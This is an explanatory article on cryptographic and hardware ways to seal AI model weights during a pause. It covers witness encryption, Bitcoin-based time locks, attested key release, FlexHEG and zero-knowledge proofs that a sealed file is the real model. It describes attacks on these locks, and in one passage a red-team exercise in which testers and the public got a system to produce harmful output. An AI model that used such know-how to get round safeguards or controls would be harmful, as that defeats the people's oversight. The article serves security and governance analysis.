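Witness encryption would let a developer lock the content key to a claim instead of to a date or a group of people. Anyone who found a *witness*, meaning evidence that the claim is true, could use that evidence to decrypt the key. Garg, Gentry and colleagues introduced the idea in *Witness Encryption and its Applications* (2013). Their examples include a message that can be opened with the solution to a newspaper crossword, and one that can be opened with a short proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The sender does not need to know the solution or proof, or even whether one exists, and does not need to be alive when someone finds it.

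A computer must be able to check the claim's witness quickly. A formal proof qualifies, however long it took to find.

### Building a lock from a puzzle

The 2013 scheme uses a puzzle called exact cover. Given a collection of sets, the solver has to choose some that together contain every item exactly once. For example, if the items are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {3}, {4} and {3, 4}, the only solution is {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

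The sender gives each item a secret number, say 2, 3, 5 and 7, and works modulo 17. The product of all four is $210 \equiv 6$, which the sender adds to a content key of 9 to get 15. The sender then publishes 15 and the product for each set, which gives 13, 5, 7 and 1 in the order above. Someone who has solved the puzzle multiplies the numbers for {1, 2, 3} and {4}:

$$13 \times 7 = 91 \equiv 6 \pmod{17}.$$

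Subtracting 6 from 15 gives the key.

With plain numbers, a solver could cheat by dividing. Multiplying the numbers for {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4} counts item 3 twice, but dividing by the number for {3} removes the extra copy and gives 6 again. This would work even if the sender had left out {4}, which would make the puzzle unsolvable. The real scheme therefore hides the numbers in a *multilinear map*, which is meant to allow multiplication of hidden numbers but not division. The pairings that drand uses allow one such multiplication, but a multilinear map has to allow many.

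Exact cover is useful because a computer can translate any claim with a quickly checkable witness into an exact cover puzzle, though the puzzle may be enormous.

### True claims that nobody can prove yet

Garg and colleagues defined security only for false claims. Their definition, called *soundness*, requires that if a claim has no witness, an attacker with realistic computing power can learn nothing about the message except its length. If a witness exists, soundness does not guarantee secrecy, even if nobody has found the witness.

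Soundness is too weak for a pause. Suppose the parties lock the content key to the claim that the inspectors' valid signature on the words "open the model" exists. A signature is a number that passes a check, and such a number exists as soon as the inspectors have a signing key, even if they never sign. The claim is therefore true from the first day, so a scheme could satisfy soundness and still let an attacker read the content key at once.

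The parties need *extractable security*, meaning that anyone who can read the message could also produce a witness. For signatures, Garg and colleagues found a way to get this from soundness, provided each statement has only one valid signature. The sender picks some random positions in the signature and encrypts the message twice. One copy opens if the signature has an even number of ones in those positions, and the other if the number is odd. Only one of these conditions can be true, and soundness protects the copy locked to the false one. An attacker who can read the other copy learns whether the number is even or odd. By repeating this with different positions, the attacker could work out the whole signature, so breaking the lock would be as hard as forging the inspectors' signature.

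In *Adaptive Witness Encryption and Asymmetric Password-based Cryptography*, Bellare and Hoang gave a counterexample showing that the 2013 definition of soundness was too weak for the applications Garg and colleagues had built on it. They proposed a stronger definition.

Extractable security may be impossible to guarantee in every situation. Someone who knows a witness could hide it inside a scrambled program that decrypts the message, and a friend given the program could then read the message without being able to produce the witness. This would do little harm in a pause, because somebody must already have met the condition. But it means designers can only hope to prove extractable security under narrower assumptions.

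### Bitcoin as a clock

A witness can also show that time has passed. *Time-lock encryption* credits Liu and colleagues with a 2018 design that uses Bitcoin's blockchain as the clock. Bitcoin's *miners* compete to add blocks of transactions to a public chain. Each block contains the hash of the previous block, and its own hash must fall below a target. Miners can only find such a block by trying huge numbers of possibilities. Bitcoin adjusts the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, or about 52,596 blocks a year.

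To seal a model for five years, a developer would encrypt the content key to the claim that 262,980 valid blocks follow today's latest one. Once miners had produced those blocks, the public chain would be the witness, and everyone with the ciphertext could open it at the same time. Nobody would have to do extra computation for the lock, since miners already do this work to earn bitcoins. Miners also hold no key shares that they could leak.

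A thief would have to build the missing blocks in private. How hard this is depends on which of Bitcoin's rules the lock enforces. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, Bitcoin compares the dates written in the blocks with the intended pace. If mining has been slow, it makes the next blocks up to four times easier to mine. *Time-lock encryption* points out that a forger could exploit this rule.

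Suppose the forger has a tenth of the miners' computing power. The first 2,016 blocks would take 20 weeks. By writing false dates in those blocks to make the work seem even slower, the forger would cut the time for the next 2,016 to five weeks, and for the 2,016 after that to less than nine days. Blocks would soon take almost no computation, and the forger would finish the five-year chain in about 27 weeks. The lock cannot detect the false dates because it has no clock.

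The developer could prevent this by setting a minimum difficulty for every block, for example half of today's. But if Bitcoin lost popularity and its miners' computing power fell by more than half, genuine blocks would no longer qualify and the model would stay sealed. Accepting a limited number of easier blocks would reduce this risk, but would also help a forger.

Growth in mining causes the opposite problem. Suppose the developer sets the minimum difficulty at today's level and the miners' total power then grows a hundredfold. Someone with 2 per cent of the new total could build valid blocks twice as fast as the public chain grows. Four years into the seal, they could produce the final year's blocks in six months. The developer therefore has to forecast hardware growth, as with a time-lock puzzle.

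A forger also gives up the bitcoins they could have earned by mining honestly. At the current reward of 3.125 bitcoins a block, mining a year's blocks at today's difficulty would earn about 164,000 bitcoins, worth billions of dollars. Losing that might deter most thieves, though perhaps not a government that thought the model would give it a decisive advantage. If mining grew a hundredfold, the same work would earn only about 1,600 bitcoins.

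The clock is less precise than its ten-minute target suggests. *Send Message to the Future* (Li, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) found that blocks took 9.8 minutes on average between July 2022 and July 2023, but varied widely. Over the 262,980 blocks of a five-year lock, the variation largely evens out, but at that average the lock would still open about five weeks early, a small error compared with those of a squaring puzzle.

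### What works in practice

Nobody can use the Bitcoin clock yet, because it needs a general form of witness encryption that is both secure and fast. In *Witness Encryption from Instance Independent Assumptions*, Gentry, Lewko and Waters (2014) noted that the only security proof for the 2013 scheme essentially assumed that the scheme was secure. They offered a framework for better proofs, but these still relied on multilinear maps. In 2015 Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia published an attack on the multilinear map that Garg and colleagues had used. The attack also broke a version of the exact-cover scheme.

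The sender can also use indistinguishability obfuscation, the program scrambling that Bitansky and colleagues used for their time-lock puzzle. The sender scrambles a program that checks a witness and prints the content key if the witness is valid. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build this kind of obfuscation from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer. It is still far too slow to use, and in general it provides only soundness.

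The size of the claim is another problem. Checking the hashes in a five-year Bitcoin chain takes more than ten billion logical steps, and the puzzle would have to represent all of them. The clock's designers suggested encrypting to a much smaller claim, that there is a valid short proof that such a chain exists. Such proofs can be a few hundred bytes long, however much computation they cover.

But in many of these proof systems, whoever runs the setup could keep a secret that lets them forge proofs. A developer who ran the setup alone could use this secret to open its own seal. The parties could instead run the setup jointly, using a method that is safe if at least one of them destroys its part of the secret.

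Witness encryption works for some restricted claims. In *Practical Witness Encryption for Algebraic Languages*, Derler and Slamanig (2015) gave up generality for speed by building a scheme that covers only certain algebraic claims. A January 2026 design for Bitcoin extended this approach, using witness encryption for a narrow class of pairing equations.

For a pause, the most useful special case is a condition that somebody has signed a particular statement. drand's date locks already work this way. *McFly* (Döttling, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2022) describes general witness encryption as efficient only in theory, and offers a practical way to encrypt messages so that they open at a future point on a blockchain, using signatures by the committee that approves the blocks. *Achieving Blockchain-Secured Cryptographic Primitives from Signature-Based Witness Encryption* (Stambler, 2025) uses a similar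 tool to design programs that a user can run only once, and only if the blockchain's next block meets a condition.

The parties to a pause could use the same method to encrypt the content key so that a signature on an agreed sentence by five of seven inspectors would decrypt it. But any five inspectors could sign in secret, just as key-holders could secretly combine their shares.

### Why a smart contract cannot hold the key

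A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain such as Ethereum. It can pay out money automatically when a condition is met, but an ordinary smart contract can't keep a key secret until then. Thousands of computers run the contract and compare their results, and all of them can read the data it uses. If a developer stored a content key in the contract with instructions to publish it in 2031, anyone running one of those computers could read it immediately. If the developer encrypted the key first, somebody would have to guard a second key.

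Systems that release secrets through smart contracts therefore rely on outside key-holders. The contract records the deadline, collects the shares and handles payments. *Time-lock encryption* examines a version in which each holder pays a deposit and gets it back, plus a fee, for revealing a share on time. Anyone who submits a holder's share early receives part of that holder's deposit, and the contract destroys the rest. A holder who sells a share early therefore risks losing the deposit if the buyer submits that share.

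However, the contract can only punish misconduct when someone submits evidence of it. If enough holders privately combine their shares and read the model, nobody can prove it, and they still collect their deposits and fees on the release date. A buyer can also reassure the holders by putting up a second deposit, which compensates them if the buyer betrays them. On an open network, one wealthy participant could pose as most of the holders, secretly open the files and collect fees for keeping them sealed. The parties to a pause could prevent this impersonation by choosing known institutions as holders, but those institutions could still combine their shares privately.

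Honest holders can also lose their deposits. In some designs, the sender publishes a hash of each share so that the contract can check what the holders reveal. Li and colleagues point out that a dishonest sender could publish false hashes, and the contract would penalise holders who had revealed the correct shares. They designed a scheme that lets anyone check the revealed secret even if the sender is dishonest, and tested a prototype with more than 1,000 transactions.

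A smart contract also cannot observe events outside its blockchain. It relies on data feeds, often called *oracles*, for information such as share prices or test results. The contract can check that the right organisation signed the data, but not that the data is true.

### Conditions that code can check

The table sorts some possible release conditions by how much a computer could check for itself.

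| Condition | What code can check | What the parties must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | drand has signed the round, or miners have produced enough blocks | drand's members, or the forecast of mining power |
| A committee votes to open | Enough members have signed | The members' honesty and judgement |
| AI incidents fall below 100 a year | The chosen organisation has signed a number below 100 | The count and the definition of an incident |
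| Someone proves that a system meets specification P | Every step of the proof | That P covers the important dangers |

Existing tools can combine date and signature conditions. The parties can split the content key in two and lock one part to a drand round and the other to a committee's signature, so that a reader needs both. They could use this to require a vote after 2030 without general witness encryption. If either condition should be enough, they can instead lock the whole key separately in each way.

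People can manipulate a reported measurement, even one that looks objective. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers ending restrictions when there are few AI-related incidents, and cites a database that lists 370 incidents for 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose. Even without manipulation, the count would describe systems already in use, and might reveal little about what a more capable sealed model would do.

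Safety tests can also give misleading results. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties had sealed a model until a system passed the first test, a truthful report of the result would have released the model shortly before the public showed that the test was too weak.

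### A proof of safety as the key

If a result came with a machine-checked proof, the parties would not have to trust whoever reported it. Software checks each step from the stated assumptions to the conclusion, so they could accept even a dishonest rival's proof if it passed. Finke discusses a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to produce such proofs about AI by extracting an understandable algorithm from a neural network's weights, then proving that the algorithm meets stated safety requirements. Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach.

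Suppose the parties nevertheless locked a model to the claim that there is an AI system with a proof that it meets specification P. If P said only that the system never produces certain dangerous instructions, a program that always printed a blank page would satisfy it, and someone could open the seal immediately. P would also have to require the system to be useful. If it did so by requiring a high score on a fixed set of questions, a program that had stored the answers would pass. Finke suggests requiring systems that could provide a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI, but nobody knows how to write that as a mathematical statement.

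The parties also have to write P before sealing the model. If researchers discovered a new kind of dangerous behaviour two years later, meeting the old specification would still open every existing copy of the ciphertext. If P turned out to be impossible to satisfy, nothing would open the ciphertext. The parties could give a committee the power to replace P, but the committee would then need a way to unlock the content key, and could use that access to open the model.

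Even a good proof might not apply to the sealed model, because it would have to be about a model that researchers could examine, and the sealed one might behave quite differently. Researchers could instead prove that a secure computing environment would contain any program running inside it, including the sealed model. But whoever opened the seal would get the weights and could run them outside that environment.

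The first company to find a valid proof could also keep it secret, open a competitor's model and leave everyone else waiting. This is less of a problem with the Bitcoin clock, because miners publish the witness as they produce it.

The condition that many people would most like to use, "alignment is solved", cannot be encoded. Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of what people intend or how much reliability is enough. The parties would have to rely on a committee to judge whether alignment is solved and sign a statement saying so.

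## Can secure hardware hold the key?

When a puzzle, a group of key-holders or witness encryption opens a seal, somebody gets the content key and can keep a copy of the weights permanently. A chip could instead hold the key, decrypt the weights internally and output only the model's answers. The parties to a pause could then run a safety test on a sealed model, or use it for a month and lock it again, without anyone getting the weights. They would have to trust the chip, its manufacturer and the software running on it.

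### Running a model that nobody can read

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent NVIDIA GPUs offer similar protection. Corvex (2026), a company that runs AI computing infrastructure, now offers a service based on this feature. It claims that readable weights exist only in the GPU's protected memory, and only while the model is running.

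Attestation lets people check remotely what a TEE is running. The hardware takes a *measurement* of the software, a short identifier such as a hash, and signs it with the chip's private key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the chip is genuine. Anyone who has approved a program can compare its measurement with the signed one, which will differ if the program has been changed even slightly.

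A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that an approved program can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so. The parties would therefore have to inspect the code before approving it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that companies can often agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without seeing all of each other's source code. It adds that sensitive uses may still need a source review, an outside audit or evidence that others can rebuild the same program from its source. Rival signatories would probably want all three.

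### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is the nearest thing to a working system for sealed weights. OPAQUE, which sells TEE software, designed this open specification for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines, and released it in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer," while existing products protect the customer from the model.

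The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The developer signs it together with a custodian, who runs a service called a key broker. The customer stores the encrypted weights, and the broker controls access to the content key. Starting the model takes four steps.

1. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge, which is a random value that works only once.
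2. The chip signs a statement that combines the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU provides signed evidence too.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the manufacturer's certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the approved list.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the content key under the temporary public key and sends it to the program. Otherwise it sends nothing.

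The challenge stops a customer from reusing a statement the machine signed last month, when it was still running approved software. The temporary key stops a dishonest machine from passing off an honest machine's statement as its own, because the dishonest machine would receive a content key that only the honest one could decrypt. The broker also has to know in advance which manifest applies, since an attacker could otherwise write and sign a more permissive one.

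NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a very similar procedure, so the general method does not depend on OPAQUE. But OPAQUE has a commercial interest in promoting its version. OPAQUE (2026) announced in February that it had raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million. Its investors include Intel Capital, and Intel makes some of the processors that WCM can use. Siddique also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, although he acknowledges several of the system's limits there.

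In a pause, the main problem would be the broker, because WCM restrains the customer but a developer that ran its own broker could release the key to itself. The parties could split the content key among seven brokers at different institutions and require five of them to approve each request. Each broker would do its own checks and send its share directly to the approved program, so no person would get the key when the model was opened if the brokers followed the procedure. Five dishonest brokers could still recover the key by combining their shares outside that program.

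### What the tests cover

OPAQUE calls WCM a developer preview. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program as one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique made two requests in it, and the software released the key for the one with an approved measurement and refused the one whose measurement was not on the list.

The reference software passes all 91 tests in a larger set, which covers manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs and the tracking of derived models. These tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the software follows its own rules, but not that a real chip protects the secrets it holds. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

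OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of how well they would withstand an attacker who has the machine in a laboratory.

A valid signature proves only that the signer has the chip's private key. Help Net Security reports that WCM cannot distinguish a key inside a chip from one that an attacker has extracted. With an extracted key, the attacker could sign a false statement that an approved program was running, and the broker would send the content key to the attacker's computer. Researchers have carried out successful physical attacks on chips of this kind. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate once it learns of the theft, but this does not take back a content key that the attacker has already received.

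A sealed frontier model would attract stronger attackers than most commercial products, possibly including the owner of the machine that holds it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to let countries test each other's models without revealing them. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

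### Locking a model again

Unlike the cryptographic locks, WCM also lets a developer withdraw access. The program must renew its permission at regular intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop running the model and erase the content key. If the interval is 24 hours, the brokers can end a safety test within a day by refusing the next request.

This works only if the approved program erases the key. The Agentic AI Foundation article notes that software can record a key as deleted without proving that the key is gone from the hardware's memory. The program also needs a reliable way to measure the 24 hours. If the machine's owner can stop the clock, the permission may never expire.

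### A clock that the owner cannot change

An owner who can move the clock forward can open a date-locked model early. A chip that releases its key on 1 January 2032 therefore cannot rely on the computer's ordinary clock, which any administrator can reset. Siddique's article requires only "a suitable time source", but choosing one is much harder for a five-year seal than for a daily renewal.

The designer could put a battery and a quartz clock in a tamper-resistant case with the chip. Accuracy would not be a serious problem, because a clock that is wrong by 20 parts in a million drifts by less than an hour in five years. The battery is a bigger risk. If it fails and the chip erases its key, the model is lost. If the clock stops instead, somebody must be able to reset it, and that person could also set it forward to the release date and unlock the model early.

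The chip could instead wait for a trusted time signal. A satellite navigation signal is a poor choice, because someone with a nearby transmitter can imitate it. A signature from drand would be safer. The designer would store drand's public key in the chip, and the chip would release the content key only after it received a valid signature for a round in January 2032. The chip would not need a battery to keep time, so it could sit in a safe without power until then. drand's members could still conspire to sign that round early, but to open the model they would need the chip as well as the ciphertext.

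### Replacing the hardware without exposing the key

Many TEEs are poorly suited to storing a key for years. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the processor protects memory with a temporary encryption key, so anything that has to survive a restart must be managed separately. The parties could leave the content key with brokers, or they could encrypt it with a key in the chip's permanent storage and lose the model if the chip failed.

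Suppose each device has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. A single device then has about a 23 per cent chance of failing within five years. If three devices each hold the key and fail independently, the chance of losing all three in that time is about 1.2 per cent, but an attacker can then target any of the three.

Replacing failed devices promptly would reduce the risk further. A surviving device could check a new device's attestation and send it the content key in encrypted form, without any person seeing the key. Corvex transfers its keys using ML-KEM, an encryption method that should resist quantum computers, and a seal would need something similar.

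The harder task is deciding in advance which replacements to accept. Nobody in 2027 knows the measurement of a program that someone will write in 2030. If the list of approved measurements is permanent, the parties cannot fix a security flaw they discover in 2029, because the corrected program will have a new measurement. If they can change the list, whoever controls it can approve a program that exports the weights.

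If the manufacturer revokes the certificates for an entire generation of chips because of a flaw, brokers that follow the rules will refuse every request from those chips. The model would then stay sealed unless the parties had newer hardware that their policy already allowed.

### Locking the key to named chips

A developer could do without a broker by encrypting the content key under the public keys of particular chips, then erasing its own copy of the content key. Each chip's private key would never leave the chip, so a stolen ciphertext would be useless on any other machine. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the developer would probably choose a whole cluster.

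Naming the chips also makes extracted keys less useful. If a broker accepts any genuine chip of an approved type, an attacker can buy one and spend years trying to extract its signing key. But if only 25 chips in a guarded building can decrypt the content key, the attacker needs access to one of those.

An ordinary chip would decrypt the key whenever its owner asked, so these chips would also need to enforce a date or condition. In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, Scher and Thiergart describe a design that might do this. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, places a secure processor beside an AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure can destroy the chip if it detects tampering.

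FlexHEG is proposed mainly as a way to check that data centres are not training forbidden models. To seal model weights, its secure processor could store the content key and pass it to the AI chip only after receiving the agreed signature, such as one from a drand round or a committee's vote. It could also prevent the chip from sending the decrypted weights to machines outside the named cluster.

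The self-destructing enclosure is useful if the parties fear an early opening more than losing the model. But a fire or faulty sensor could destroy a chip, and a rival that wanted the model gone could set off the sensor. Keeping a spare cluster in another country would protect against this.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They thought most of the verification methods in their report needed years of research before anyone could use them. A developer that wanted to seal a model immediately would have to either rely on ordinary TEEs or store the content key in a separate secure device and leave the model unused.

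### A puzzle that only one chip can solve

Sayadi and colleagues also use hardware, but to fix the speed differences that make software puzzles unpredictable. Both making and solving their *physical time-lock puzzle* require a particular chip. The chip contains a *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing variations. Circuits with the same design therefore give different outputs, and in theory nobody can copy a given circuit.

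To make a small puzzle, the maker picks a secret number, say 3, hashes it with a label, runs the hash through the circuit and publishes the output. A solver tries 0, 1, 2 and then 3, which gives the published output. The solver has to use the circuit four times, while the maker used it once. The secret is more likely to be a smaller number, so counting up from zero is the quickest way to search.

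A solver might find a single secret number early or late, so the full puzzle uses many numbers and hashes them together to form the key. The early and late finds then largely cancel out. More computers don't help, because every guess has to go through the same circuit. This restriction also gets around the limit that Mahmoody and colleagues proved for hash-based puzzles, because their proof assumed that a solver could make many queries at once.

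Sayadi and colleagues built a prototype on an FPGA. The puzzle in their longest test used 6,000 secret numbers and took about two minutes to make. Solving it took seven days, three hours and 37 minutes. The solver made 38.5 million queries at about 16 milliseconds each, which was only 1.5 per cent more than they had predicted. At the same settings, a five-year puzzle would take about nine hours to make.

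The circuit is slightly noisy. About 2 per cent of the bits in an answer change when someone repeats a question, so the solver accepts any answer close enough to the published one. The maker also publishes error-correcting data, which can correct some of the secret numbers if the solver gets them wrong.

A cheat can also use the error-correction data to skip work. In the seven-day test, there had to be enough of this data to fill in at least 110 missing numbers, so someone who could read the circuit without errors could skip at least 110 of the 6,000 searches, or nearly 2 per cent of the delay. Under the same analysis, even $2^{80}$ guesses on ordinary computers would save only about five more searches. A five-year lock would open about a month early, a much smaller advantage than an FPGA has over an ordinary processor on a squaring puzzle.

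These estimates fail if someone can predict the circuit's answers. Software models trained by machine learning on a sample of questions and answers have defeated many PUF designs. An attacker could run such a model on any number of computers. At a million answers a second, it would finish the seven-day puzzle in less than 40 seconds. Sayadi and colleagues acknowledge that designing PUFs that resist such modelling remains an open problem, and offer their prototype only as a test of timing and error correction.

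The delay also depends partly on how long the circuit spends on each measurement. The designers set this to 10,000 clock cycles, and an owner who could reduce that number might get answers faster. Sayadi and colleagues therefore assume a tamper-proof enclosure. A secure chip with an ordinary clock would need the same protection, so the physical puzzle does not remove the need to trust the enclosure.

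Circuits become noisier as they age and may eventually produce more errors than the published data can correct, which could cause the opening to fail. Sayadi and colleagues suggest making later parts of a long puzzle more tolerant of errors, but they have not tested this over a ten-year period.

Solving the puzzle requires the original chip, or token, so a thief who copies the files cannot start in secret. The parties could keep the token in a guarded room and watch it working. But if someone loses or breaks the only token, the model is lost, even if every copy of the ciphertext survives. The developer could reduce this risk by splitting the content key among three tokens, each with its own puzzle, so that any two would be enough to recover it. It would have to do this before erasing the key, because nobody can replace a lost or broken token.

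## How would others know that the sealed file is the model and the only copy?

A developer could cheat by sealing a worthless file and continuing to use the real model, or by sealing the real model and keeping a readable copy. Either way, the other parties would see 2 terabytes of random-looking data. Cryptography can help a good deal against a worthless file, but hardly at all against a hidden copy.

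### Making sure the lock opens

Rivest and colleagues warned that a timed message could be junk even if the sender proves that the agents hold valid shares of the key. They added that a sender could in principle prove some properties of the message without revealing it, but that this would be difficult.

The simplest precaution is a hash commitment, in which the developer hashes the weights together with a random number and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, and the developer cannot later swap in different weights that match it. But the developer could hash a junk file instead of the model, and others would find out only when the seal opened.

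Dan Boneh and Moni Naor's *timed commitment*, published in 2000, gives an earlier guarantee for time-lock puzzles. The maker publishes a few values from the chain of squarings and proves them correct. In the earlier puzzle, with $n = 253$ and a starting value of 2, the values after one, two, four and eight squarings are 4, 16, 9 and 31. Four squarings raise a number to the 16th power, so $2^{16} \equiv 9$ and $9^{16} \equiv 31$. If the maker can show that the same exponent leads from 2 to 9 and from 9 to 31, anyone who accepts the 9 must accept the 31.

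The maker can show this without revealing the exponent. It picks a random number, say 5, and sends $2^5 = 32$ and $9^5 \equiv 100$. The checker replies with a random number of its own, say 3. The maker sends $5 + 3 \times 16 = 53$, and the checker confirms that

$$2^{53} \equiv 32 \times 9^3 \equiv 52, \qquad 9^{53} \equiv 100 \times 31^3 \equiv 25 \pmod{253}.$$

The full exponent would be far too long to write down, but the maker knows the primes and can shorten it. A thirty-day puzzle needs only about 41 of these links. The published values include the halfway one, so the maker has to double the number of squarings, as in Dragchute. A solver can then be sure of recovering whatever string the maker committed to.

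Doweck and Eyal (2020), in *Multi-Party Timed Commitments*, call this guarantee "ensured output" and obtain it differently. All the parties together generate a public key, so no single maker can build a faulty puzzle. A matching private key must exist, but nobody knows it, and someone has to compute it to open the messages. Many computers can share that search, so the method suits an auction better than a seal that must last for years.

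If key-holders guard the content key, the developer can use *verifiable encryption* to prove that an encrypted message contains a particular secret. Suppose the key is 9 and the developer has published it hidden in a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add numbers hidden this way without reading them. The developer splits the key into 14 and 12, which add up to 9 modulo 17, publishes hidden versions of both, and encrypts both to the key-holder. The checker confirms that the two hidden numbers add up to the hidden key, then chooses one of them. The developer reveals that number and shows that the matching encrypted message contains it.

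If one encryption in a pair contained junk, the checker would have an even chance of choosing it. The developer repeats the procedure with 40 fresh splits. To stop the key-holder from recovering the key, the developer would have to put junk in every pair and escape detection all 40 times, which has a probability of about one in a trillion.

### Proving that the file is the model

The developer still has to show that the key opens a working model. It can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The claim would be that the committed weights give a certain reply to a certain prompt.

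The commitment is usually a *Merkle tree*. The developer hashes each block of the file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that the model produced a reply, the developer also commits to the intermediate numbers in the model's computation and shows that they fit together. Random checks make this take much less computation than repeating the work. For example, checking the product of two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers directly takes a billion multiplications. Multiplying both sides of the equation by the same random column of numbers takes only three million, and a wrong product is very unlikely to pass.

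These proofs used to take too long to produce for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a later system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That test used Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights.

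In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published FlashProve, which handles the same model at about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 GPU. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to verify. Proving still uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

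That overhead matters for a company answering millions of customers, but a seal needs only one test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a FlashProve proof normally covers one new token following a prompt of up to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the reported speed, proving the answers to a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one GPU.

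Computing the commitment would also take a practical amount of time. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, FlashProve would need a little over an hour and a half for a trillion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a different method on models of up to 13 billion weights and measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about a day and a half.

Infobae's report says that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg's system proves longer texts, including 16,384 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in under seven minutes, but it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

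Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this is not the model customers use. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original only 86 per cent of the time. Song proposes spot-checking the original arithmetic instead, but at the default settings a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Song's objection is less serious for a seal, because the developer can seal the whole-number version alongside the original, and the proof would then cover a file in the seal.

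The developer also has to prove that the ciphertext contains the committed weights. Suppose it encrypts the weights by combining them with the output of BLAKE3, a fast hash function, keyed with the content key. Each step of the hash covers 64 bytes, so a 2-terabyte file needs about 31 billion steps. Solberg's system takes 2.8 millionths of a second to prove the logic of one step, so proving the logic of all of them would take about a day on one GPU. This estimate excludes the time needed to commit to the intermediate values, which Solberg had not measured.

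Checking a random sample would take much less computation. A sample of 500 blocks of 64 kilobytes each takes about half a million steps, or less than two seconds at the same rate. If 1 per cent of the file were junk, the sample would reveal it more than 99 per cent of the time. No one seems to have built this for a sealed model, and the developer would need a zero-knowledge version to keep its weights secret.

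Even a complete set of proofs shows only that the committed weights gave certain answers. The inspectors should choose their questions after the developer has committed to the weights, or the developer could train a small model on the answers. They should also compare the replies with ones the model gave while it was in service. An unreleased model has no such record, so a developer could submit a weaker version from the same training run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of model properties as an unsolved problem.

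### Sealing the model before witnesses

The parties can avoid most of this mathematics by watching the developer seal the model. The procedure could go as follows.

1. Inspectors send prompts to the model while it is still in service and record the replies.
2. The developer loads the weights onto a computer that all the parties have examined and that has no network connection. The inspectors repeat their prompts and add new ones.
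3. Each party enters a secret random number. The computer combines the numbers to make the content key, encrypts the weights and locks the key.
4. The computer opens the lock with a temporary duplicate of whatever would open it, decrypts the file and checks that its hash matches the original weights.
5. The parties sign the hash of the ciphertext, then wipe or destroy the computer's memory.

The fourth step works for a puzzle, because its maker has a shortcut to the solution, or for key-holders who bring their shares. With drand, nobody can produce the future signature, so the parties would have to check the software that creates the lock instead.

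The developer never sees the content key in this procedure, so it does not have to prove that it erased the key. The work is also quick, since reading a 2-terabyte file at 4 gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes. The replies in the second step may differ slightly from those in the first, because rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic can change with the software and the number of requests a machine handles at once. Inspectors would have to reproduce the original set-up closely or allow for small differences.

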